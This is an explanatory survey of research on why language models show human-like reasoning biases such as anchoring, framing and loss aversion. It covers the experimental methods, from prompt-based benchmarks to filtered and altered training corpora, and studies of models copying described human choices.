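# Which properties of training data give language models human-like reasoning biases

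## Language models, next-token prediction and human reasoning biases

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. After training on an enormous body of writing, it can translate, write computer code, answer questions and work through problems in logic and probability. On some of these problems, language models make the same mistakes as people. They may rate a detailed description as more probable than a more general one that covers it, or switch their choice when only the wording of the options has changed. Psychologists call such mistakes cognitive biases and have documented them in people for more than half a century. Much of the research on why language models show these biases examines which measurable properties of the training data, such as how often items occur or which items occur together, lead to human-like errors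 and which make no difference.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the context "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "that" 0.08, and the remaining 0.15 goes to a fourth token, "your". Suppose the training text in fact continues with "all". The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next: −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Over a stretch of T tokens the loss is the average

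L = (1/T) Σ −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it),

and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that this average falls. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers.

This loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. For example, suppose that after a certain context "all" follows 60% of the time and "the" follows 40% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. An ideal predictor would therefore reproduce the frequencies of its text, including the frequency of false statements and bad arguments. In practice, most long contexts occur only once, so there are no frequencies to match and the network has to extrapolate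 from similar contexts. The loss formula does not determine how it extrapolates.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which developers apply this procedure to billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. It produces a base model, which only continues text but can answer questions because answers are probable continuations of questions. When a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", the next token is likely to be "Charles", followed by "Darwin". Instruction tuning then continues the training, with the same loss, on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages in modern models: preference alignment, in which the model learns to produce whichever of two responses a rater chose, and reinforcement learning on multi-step problems that have a clear right answer. The last stage rewards correct reasoning,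 which pretraining does not do directly. A bias in a finished chatbot could have entered at any of these stages, so some researchers study base models, and others train small models from scratch, starting from random weights, on data they control completely.

### Heuristics, biases and norms

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, a major influence on the study of cognitive biases, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people assess probabilities with a small number of heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard assessment with an easier one. They compared this to how people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works reasonably well because farther objects in any one scene look less sharp, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the direction of the error, which distinguishes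 a bias from noise.

People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how much that person resembles their idea of an engineer. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds in the group multiplied by a factor that depends only on the sketch. That factor is the same in both conditions, so the odds should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition as in the second. The subjects gave nearly the same answers in both. When a sketch was written to carry no relevant information, they put the chance at one half whatever the make-up of the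 group, although they used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch. The paper also describes two other heuristics. These are availability, or judging how common something is by the instances that come to mind, and adjustment from an anchor, or estimating a number by starting from whatever value is at hand.

Calling the subjects' answers biased means judging them against Bayes' rule. A pattern of responses counts as a cognitive bias only if it departs from some such norm. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the classic norms as logic, probability theory and the maximisation of expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability.

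Some norms of reasoning determine a right answer. For example, Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said about the same. Small samples stray further from the average, so the smaller hospital should record about 55 such days a year, against about 25 for the larger. Other norms require only consistency. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) illustrates the framing effect with a preference for a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". Neither choice is wrong by itself, but the two descriptions are equivalent and should get the same response. It can also be unclear which norm applies. Someone who rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable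 has made a logical error, which psychologists call belief bias, one form of the content effect. Outside a logic test, though, an unbelievable conclusion is a fair reason to doubt the premises.

This last difficulty underlies a long disagreement about what human biases show. Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics were useful on the whole, but they and their successors used errors as the main evidence about how people think, and catalogued dozens of biases. Another tradition begins with the environment. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that good decision strategies must suit both the structure of the world and the limits of the mind, so it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough. Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed this into the theory of ecological rationality, which holds that simple heuristics succeed because they exploit regularities in natural environments. John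 Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, derives behaviour from people's goals and surroundings while assuming as few mental limitations as possible. In his approach, an apparent bias often reflects a mismatch between the laboratory task and the environment that shaped the strategy.

Lieder and Griffiths think some biases will remain even in a mind perfectly fitted to its surroundings, because exact solutions to many everyday problems take far more computation than a brain can perform. They borrow the standard of bounded optimality from computer science. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. A resource-rational account of a bias shows that the strategy behind it makes the best use of limited time and processing power.

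Both traditions often accept the same observations. A researcher in the error tradition would record that people overestimate distances in haze, while one in the adaptation tradition would ask how often people have to judge distances in haze. That question has a counterpart for language models, whose environment is their training data. Researchers can count what is in that data, rewrite it and train the model again, which they can't do with a person's upbringing.

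### Other meanings of "bias"

Statisticians also use the word "bias" for the gap between the average of an estimate and the true value. A kitchen scale that reads five grams heavy on average is biased in this sense, even though it does not reason. Statistical bias is not always a fault. A statistician may accept some bias to get estimates that vary less from sample to sample and are closer to the true value overall.

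Social bias means stereotyped or unfair treatment of groups of people. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that repeatedly meets sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with men. Some writers treat social and cognitive bias together. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) does so on the ground that models acquire both from human language. However, the two are worth separating because they are judged by different norms. A model could match the true proportion of men among professors exactly, and so satisfy probability theory, while still treating individual women unfairly. From here on, "bias" alone means cognitive bias.

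### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

The pretraining loss has no term for valid inference, sound probabilities, sensible choices or resemblance to human error. It is therefore puzzling that models trained on it reason at all, and more puzzling that they make some of the same mistakes as people.

The puzzle became a subject of experiments largely through *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023). Binz and Schulz treated OpenAI's GPT-3, then among the largest language models, as a participant in psychology experiments. They began with twelve vignettes, short hypothetical scenarios that psychologists give to people. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken and politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist. GPT-3 chose the second, as many people do, but that option cannot be more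 likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer, 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

Six of GPT-3's twelve answers were correct, and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make. Counting all twelve as human-like overstates the resemblance, because it includes correct answers to problems that most people get wrong. In Wason's card task, for instance, the subject sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick A and 4, whereas GPT-3 picked the correct cards, A and 7.

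Results were similarly mixed for choices between gambles. Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, and it showed three. It preferred certain outcomes to risky ones that were worth slightly more, its choices changed depending on whether the options were described as gains or losses, and it gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities.

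The vignettes were also an unreliable test. When the researchers listed the four cards in a different order, GPT-3 picked A and K. When they deliberately mistyped the price problem so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. Binz and Schulz pointed out that the famous scenarios had probably been in the training data, a problem called contamination, and cited Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) raised the same concern in a published reply, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*. They wrote that the results might reflect human-made content that the model repeats rather than a similar mental process.

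To get round this, Binz and Schulz also generated new problems by program. On a task of learning from experience which of two options pays better, GPT-3 earned more than people did overall. On a task about cause and effect, some of its answers were neither correct nor human-like. An earlier version of the paper, Binz and Schulz (2022), reports that on the first task GPT-3 tended to choose whichever option it had seen more often, for no good reason. It conjectures that this was partly due to next-word training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again soon. The conjecture anticipated much later work by tracing a flaw in decision-making to a property of text, and researchers can test such a conjecture by changing the training text.

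The findings soon became outdated. In October 2023, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported that the intuitive errors had disappeared in ChatGPT. The method lasted longer, and in October 2026 *The Long Road to the Same Answer* called behavioural experiments from psychology a standard tool for studying language models.

### Rival explanations

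*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists training data, network design and alignment training as possible causes of human-like reasoning biases. Each position in the network can draw only on earlier tokens, so the design may favour some orderings whatever the data. Alignment training can pass on the biases of human raters. There is no agreement even among explanations that begin with the data.

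Language models may have human-like reasoning biases because they copy people, whose shortcuts in reasoning are all through the text they write, as *CogBias* (2026) supposes. Human biases also fill the scientific literature, which *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) suspects of becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another possible explanation is that models favour whatever is probable as text, so they choose a familiar phrase or a believable conclusion over a correct but less likely one. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) propose that the statistical structure of the data can be enough, even when the data contains no human prose. Sceptics hold that the resemblance is partial or comes from the test. Results reviewed in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) support this view, since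 many of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people give.

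## How psychology experiments are run on language models

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to choose between these explanations. They adapt behavioural tests from psychology to measure whether a model shows a bias and how strongly. These tests rarely reveal where the bias came from, because a finished model has learned from too much text for anyone to trace an answer to its source. Researchers look for causes by changing the training data and training a model again.

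### Control and treatment prompts

To test for anchoring, a psychologist shows two groups of people different irrelevant numbers and then asks both groups the same question. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked their subjects what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The experimenter can detect this bias without knowing the right answer, because a random number should not affect the estimates.

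The same language model can serve as both the control group and the treatment group. Researchers ask it a control version of a question and, in a separate conversation, a treatment version that differs only in the feature they expect to trigger the bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases and ran them on 20 models available in 2024. Both anchoring templates describe a manager who has to allocate a resource. The control asks what level the manager chooses, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" and then asks the same question as the control.

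OpenAI's GPT-4o filled the gaps in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios, using the same details in both versions of each test. In one scenario, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets a budget for promoting a new service on social media. There were five tests per scenario for each bias, or 30,000 in total. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three.

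Experiments need this variety because a model's answer to a single vignette can depend on accidental details, as GPT-3's did when Binz and Schulz reordered the four cards. Lin's methods guide, *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), recommends varying the wording, order and format of tasks, and writing new items to avoid contamination.

To turn a pair of answers into a bias score between −1 and 1, Malberg and colleagues use the formula

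m = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|),

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and y₁ and y₂ are reference points on the answer scale. The factor k is 1 or −1 and sets the sign to suit the order of the options.

For example, suppose a model chooses 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment, both reference points are 90% (the option nearest the anchor of 87%), and k is 1. The control answer is 40 points from the reference point and the treatment answer is 20 points from it, so the anchor has halved the distance and the score is (40 − 20)/40 = 0.5. A treatment answer of 90% would score 1, an unchanged answer would score 0, and a move away from the anchor to 30% would score (40 − 60)/60, or about −0.33.

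When both reference points are zero, the formula becomes k(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂), which most of the tests use. With k = −1, the same two answers then give 20/70, or 0.29. Researchers can therefore use the scores to rank models on one bias, but a score of 0.5 on one bias does not necessarily mean a stronger effect than 0.3 on another.

A single pair is weak evidence because an answer may change at random, so each bias is measured by the average over its 1,000 pairs. For anchoring, the 20 models averaged 0.39, ranging from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. A baseline that picked options at random averaged 0.00 because its changes in the two directions cancelled out. Malberg and colleagues also report the average size of the scores over all biases, ignoring sign. On that measure, the random baseline scored 0.54, while the models ranged from 0.30 to 0.40. An unsigned score evidently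 reflects random variation as well as bias, so it can't show by itself that a model is biased. The sign also shows whether a bias runs in the human direction. On status quo bias, the models averaged −0.42, meaning they favoured change, whereas people tend to keep things as they are.

Even a clear positive score on an anchoring test may not show a bias. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects could see that their number came from a random wheel, but a question about allocating more than 87% might come from someone who knows the business, in which case it would be reasonable to treat the number as a hint.

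Models also favour options based on their position in a list. *CogBias* reports that three models picked the first option in about 78% of a set of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for a reasoning bias.

Some researchers give a model the same prompt many times and treat each reply as a separate participant. The replies differ because a model normally draws each token at random from its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Near zero, the model almost always picks the more likely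 option. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the variation in their results comes from the scenarios.

A hundred replies to one prompt all come from one distribution, so they are not equivalent to replies from a hundred people. Collecting more of them gives a more exact estimate of how the model answers that wording, but only testing more scenarios can show whether another wording would reverse the result. The spread of the replies also doesn't represent differences between people. Lin cites evidence that models often fail to capture the diversity of human responses.

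### Ways of reading an answer

The simplest way to get an answer is to read the text the model generates. Malberg and colleagues let each model reason freely about the options, then sent a second prompt to extract its choice. This method works with any chatbot, but it can hide a bias. Suppose that in the control condition a model gives the 50% option a probability of 0.9 and the 70% option 0.1, and that the anchor changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature zero the model answers 50% both times, so its measured bias is zero, although its average allocation has risen from 52% to 58%.

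Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can compare them directly, even for a base model or a very small one, which might not follow instructions. The smallest model in the benchmark, Llama 3.2 1B, failed to choose an option in 33% of tests, so its low bias scores are hard to interpret.

Prompting a model and measuring its word probabilities directly can give different results, even on grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The direct method gives the model an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The prompting method quotes the opening and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered this question perfectly would produce the same probabilities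 both ways, but the six models did not. Direct measurement generally gave results as good as prompting or better, and the results diverged more as the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction.

Hu and Levy explain that a prompt tests both whether a model has learned a regularity and whether it can report the result of applying it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the regularity. Their experiments covered word prediction, plausibility and grammar in models that are now old, and did not include cognitive biases. However, prompted answers and probabilities could also differ in tests of bias. A model might assign a higher probability to the biased option before it reasons, then reach the correct one by reasoning in text. The text better indicates what users will see, while a base model's probabilities are closer to what it learned in pretraining. Measuring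 probabilities directly has also become harder with commercial models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

A third method examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *CogBias* used pairs of prompts that gave the same task but advised the model either to trust a mental shortcut or to distrust it. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was then trained to tell from the activations which advice the model had received. It was right 97.8% of the time on average. This accuracy partly reflects the different wording of the two prompts, and a probe can find information that has no effect on the answer. Changing the activations is a stronger test. Shifting them away from the "biased" direction reduced biased responses by 26–32%. In one model, Qwen, the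 same treatment for judgement biases lowered performance on unrelated benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points, so the direction was not specific to bias.

### From finished models to new training data

The cheapest way to look for causes is to compare finished models. Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 on fees for running models in their whole benchmark project. Such a comparison gives every model the same test, but the models differ in data, size, network design and later training. Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's size or general capability and the strength of its biases. If they had found one, any of the other differences could have explained it. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, as Lin recommends, holds the pretraining constant, and Itzhak and colleagues went further by swapping instruction datasets between models. These designs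 can show that a stage of training changed a bias, but they cannot identify which property of the pretraining text produced the bias.

In continued pretraining, researchers take an existing model and train it further on text they have written or generated, such as thousands of passages in which people commit a particular fallacy. This takes relatively little compute because the model can already produce fluent text. The researchers control the added text but not what the model learned earlier. If the bias grows in this model but not in a copy trained on the same amount of neutral text, then the added text can cause the bias, though the bias the model started with may have had another source.

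Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, used a small-scale version of this design. They took language models trained on child-directed speech, taught each copy an invented verb, "pilk", through a single sentence, and then measured how probable the verb had become in a different construction. Any difference between copies of a model must therefore come from features of the sentence each one was trained on.

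Researchers can control everything a model is trained on by removing something from the original corpus and training a new model from random weights. This method is called filtered-corpus training or controlled rearing, a term from research on animals. It can show whether a model needs a particular feature of natural text to acquire some behaviour. The main drawback is that it requires repeated training. For one experiment with and without a filter, Warstadt (2023) described training 48 models: two conditions, four corpus sizes from a million to a billion words, written and spoken text, and three runs of each combination. Such models are much smaller than commercial ones, and nobody can train models at commercial scale to test every hypothesis.

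Researchers can also alter text instead of deleting it, which lets them separate properties that occur together in natural language. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, asked how learners come to reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Learners could be relying on how rarely "last" occurs in the passive, or on its meaning, since lasting an hour does not change the hour. To test these separately, they altered a 100-million-word corpus, making passives of one verb much rarer and giving another verb the kinds of subjects and objects that occur with ordinary passive verbs. Frequency and meaning each had an independent effect, but together they did not fully explain the difference between the verbs.

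Other researchers rewrite an entire corpus. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) describes swapping pairs of elements, such as verbs and their objects, in every sentence. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reports training identical models on ten languages with altered word order, using 650,000 sentences of parliamentary speeches for each language.

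Wholly invented data offers the most control. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) describes an artificial grammar with a set of on/off switches. One switch sets whether the subject comes before or after the rest of the sentence. K switches define 2^K languages, so six give 64 languages that differ only in known ways. Small models can learn such data with little compute, and contamination is impossible. If a bias appears, the built-in structure, the network and its training procedure are together enough to produce it. The same reasoning applies to Zhu and colleagues' training on arithmetic. Invented data can't show that models trained on ordinary text acquire the bias in the same way.

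### Two filtered corpora

Experiments on grammar are the clearest examples of filtering. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" does not normally go with a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 such phrases in a 100-million-word corpus, about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained some models on the full corpus and others on a version without these phrases, then tested both on 2,027 new examples.

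Each example came with four corrupted versions, such as one with the adjective and the number swapped ("a five beautiful days"). The models scored every version by

(1/length) · log [p(phrase | preceding words) / p(phrase from word frequencies alone)],

which keeps rare words and long phrases from distorting the comparison. An answer counted as correct only if the proper phrase beat all four corruptions. Models trained on the full corpus were correct 70% of the time, and those that had never met the construction managed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the comparisons as four independent coin tosses. A more cautious figure is 20%, since one of five randomly scored phrases comes out on top a fifth of the time. The models cleared either bar.

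The result is convincing largely because its control conditions each test another possible explanation. The search might have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald planted 300 phrases with a scrambled word order in the corpus to imitate such leftovers. The scores hardly changed, so a few leftovers could not explain the 47%. To check whether a model would learn any word order this well, they replaced all the original phrases with the order "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that version reached only 37% on the scrambled order, below the 47% that other models reached on a real construction they had never seen. Simple models that track only runs of two or four words got every example wrong, which makes short word sequences an unlikely explanation.

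The remaining text must therefore have contained clues to the unseen phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also deleted sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural measurement counts as one thing, the unseen phrases became less probable. They added other sentences to each filtered corpus so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. They also tried deleting a very large random set of unrelated utterances, which had a smaller effect than the targeted deletions, so the loss of text alone did not cause the drop.

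They also kept the construction in the training data but varied the words used in it. They made two sets of equal size from the 2,448 phrases, one with a wide range of adjectives, numbers and nouns and one with a narrow range. In most comparisons, the models generalised better from the varied set, which suggests that variety matters as well as frequency.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, used filtering to study a preference that psychologists had already found in people. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". In experiments with made-up languages, people who have seen only one modifier at a time still tend to put adjectives closest to the noun, then numbers, then words like "this", even when their native language has a different order. To limit models' experience in a similar way, Popadich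 and Steinert-Threlkeld took a 100-million-token sample of Wikipedia and replaced every noun phrase that combined these kinds of modifier with simpler phrases, so that "these two dogs" would become "these dogs" and "two dogs".

Researchers trained models of three sizes, with five random starts for each, and compared the probabilities the models gave to two word orders in 150 phrases. The smallest models favoured the order people prefer in 76.0% of cases, the middle size in 73.3% and the largest in 70.0%, where chance is 50%. A leading explanation for the human preference is that adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numbers are, and numbers more than "this" or "those". The corpus had this pattern, but it predicted the models' choices in only 52–54% of cases. The models' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", while people's is typically strongest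 for phrases like "these fluffy dogs".

The filter left in more evidence than one might infer from the 76%. It ignored ordinary articles, so "the two dogs" could stay, and a model might extend that order to "these two dogs". This cannot be the full explanation, because "the fluffy dogs" could stay too, yet the models' preference was weakest for "these fluffy dogs". Still, the gap in the filter shows how hard it is to remove all the evidence for a pattern. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, meaning examples of the pattern itself, from indirect evidence, from which a learner has to infer the pattern. Most filters remove only direct evidence.

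In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence for a grammatical pattern remains outside the sentences that contain it. For 15 patterns, they estimated how strongly each training sentence supported a model's correct preferences. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, then retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. For every pattern in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. A reasoning bias that survived the removal of every explicit example of a fallacy could likewise still come from the rest of the training text.

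### What makes a data property minimal

A data property is minimal for a bias if training on data with that property produces the bias and removing any part of the property makes the bias disappear. Suppose the candidates are skewed word frequencies, words that occur in clusters, and a fixed order of events. For a full test, researchers train models on all eight combinations, including none of the three. With three random starts per combination, they train 24 models. If skewed frequencies and clusters produce the bias together but neither does alone, the pair is minimal.

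More than one property can be minimal. For example, a fixed order of events might also produce the same bias by itself. Whether a property counts as minimal also depends on the network, which properties the researchers varied, and how large an effect they count as a bias. Misra and Mahowald's deletions support only the weaker claim that sentences like "five miles is a long way to go" help models learn the rarer construction. Nobody has shown that these sentences would be enough without the rest of English.

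## The view that models copy biased people

Copying from people is the most common explanation for human-like errors in language models, and many researchers treat it as background. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of eight biases in 45 models, mentions it in the introduction and then goes on to measure the biases. The title of *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) is a slogan for the idea. The paper discusses a fallacy in which people are told that a hand of cards holds either an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack, and then that it holds an ace. They tend to conclude that it holds a queen, but a hand with a king, a jack and an ace fits both statements and has no queen. According to HAILab's *Humans In Humans Out*, a web page on the same research programme, models' mistakes look more like human fallacies as the models improve, as one would expect if models that predict text better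 also copy people more closely.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. People show cognitive biases in their judgements and choices.
2. The text people write carries these biases, both in accounts of what people chose and in descriptions of the experiments that revealed them.
3. A model that predicts this text well has to learn its regularities, including the biased ones.
4. When a user asks the model for a choice of its own, it answers as the people in the text would.

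If all four hold, models will show human biases. A stronger version adds that copying is the only important source of these biases. Zhu and colleagues trained models on arithmetic alone and the models still made human-like choices, which is evidence against the stronger version.

*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model that predicts human language this well is bound to capture parts of the process that produced it, and that this process includes people's prejudices as well as their grammar and understanding of everyday physics. The paper's examples are mostly social biases, but the same reasoning would apply to cognitive ones.

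Everyday language seems to carry some attitudes to risk, and Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, points to proverbs as examples. "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" advises caution when there is something to gain, while "desperate times call for desperate measures" advises risk when things are going badly. This roughly matches prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles.

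A psychology textbook usually gives both the popular answer to a problem and the correct one. A good predictor should favour the popular answer after the words "most participants chose" and the correct one after "the correct answer is". A model can therefore learn that people are biased without being biased itself, and the training loss doesn't determine which answer it will give when a user asks what it would choose. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found several human effects in GPT-3 but not anchoring, one of the best-known biases. They left open whether the model had imitated the effects or reinvented them.

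### Models that read about other people's choices

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih described people's behaviour to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, then asked the models to make their own choices. They usually ran each model 100 separate times in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. According to the prompt, people nevertheless prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 to 28, and so on. The names were swapped in half the runs. The model then chose between a lottery, which paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a certain amount of one currency. When the certain amount was 10, both options were worth the same at the official rate, and 37.5% of runs followed the popular preference, taking the certain amount when it came in the favoured currency but not otherwise. When the certain amount was 5, following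 the preference cost half the money, and the share fell to 17.0%. Following the preference isn't obviously a mistake, since a currency that people favour may be easier to spend whatever the official rate.

In the second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih reversed the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Someone with no preference between the currencies would make the same choices, because each gives the larger number. The models still tended to infer a preference for the currency people had chosen, and GPT-4o did so in every run. That inference is logically invalid, but the prompt encouraged it by stating that people treat the two currencies differently and then listing four cases in which they took Tenits. A human reader might assume that the cases were there to illustrate a preference. Without a human comparison group, it is hard to know whether the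 inference is a failing of models or an ordinary way of reading the prompt.

The other studies concern loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Researchers express its strength as a coefficient, λ. If λ is 2, losing $5 matters as much as winning $10, and if λ is 1, there is no loss aversion. Someone offered a coin toss to win G or lose L should accept when G is greater than λL.

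In the third study, the prompt described a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin flip that would either win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version, the participants were loss averse. Half accepted a possible loss of $3, but 55% refused at $4 and 60% at $5. In the other version, most people accepted possible losses of up to $6 and refused only at $7. The fictitious experiment had either 10,583 or 43 participants. The model then accepted or refused the same six bets.

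To estimate λ for a run, Yechiam and Tarabeih divided $6 by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest loss it accepted, then averaged the two ratios. A run that accepted a $4 loss and refused a $5 loss scores (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35. The scale is coarse near 1 because the losses rise in whole dollars. A model that only maximises expected value accepts a $5 loss, refuses a $7 loss and could do either at $6. It scores (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.10 if it refuses the $6 loss and (6/7 + 6/6)/2 = 0.93 if it accepts.

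After reading a report about loss-averse people, Qwen averaged 1.74. Someone who accepts a $3 loss but refuses a $4 loss scores 1.75, and the fictitious participants did roughly that. GPT-4o moved less, to 1.26 with the large sample and 1.22 with the small one. After the other report, about people Yechiam and Tarabeih call gain seeking, Qwen averaged about 0.93 and GPT-4o 1.07. The majority's choices in that report lose no expected value, so a model could match them either by copying or by calculating expected value. The loss-averse condition gives clearer evidence of copying, because Qwen usually refused to risk $4 for an equal chance of $6, even though refusing gives up $1 on average.

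The number of participants had no detectable effect on the models' answers. A reasoner with no other information would guess the average of either sample, but these models apparently started close to no loss aversion, so a report on 43 people should have moved them less than a report on 10,583. When GPT-4o decided on all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reports changed its answers only on the even bet, where copying people loses no money on average.

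The fourth study replaced the fictitious reports with abstracts of real meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The average human λ was 1.96 in the first, 1.31 in the second, and 1.07 in the third, which Yechiam co-wrote. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the third. With the full papers in the prompt, the values were 1.52 and 1.08. The first paper explicitly presents loss aversion as a bias, yet it produced the most loss-averse answers, so Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The effect on Qwen was much smaller, with coefficients of 1.17 and 1.05. Qwen had followed the fictitious participants closely when the prompt contained their answers to the same bets, so it may copy specific answers more readily than a tendency described in general terms.

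The fourth study's prompts also told the models to use only the information provided, which included little besides how people behave. The models' loss-averse answers could therefore reflect obedience to that instruction. The fictitious experiments didn't include it, so they are better evidence that models readily copy people. However, none of the four studies changed what the models had learned in training. A paper in the prompt is directly available to the model when it answers, while a paper in the training data is a tiny part of trillions of tokens, many of which contradict it.

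### Loss aversion without a prompt

When it was given no paper to read, GPT-4o had a loss aversion coefficient of 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as slight loss aversion, but a model with none would score 1.10 on their scale by refusing the even bet. Qwen gave slightly more weight to gains than to losses. Both models' training data presumably included a great deal of writing about loss aversion, so the strong form of the imitation view predicts much higher coefficients.

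Other measurements are similar. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between certain amounts and 50–50 gambles for up to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with a classic estimate of 2.25 for people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), larger models generally fit prospect theory better, but λ was above 1 in some models and below 1 in others.

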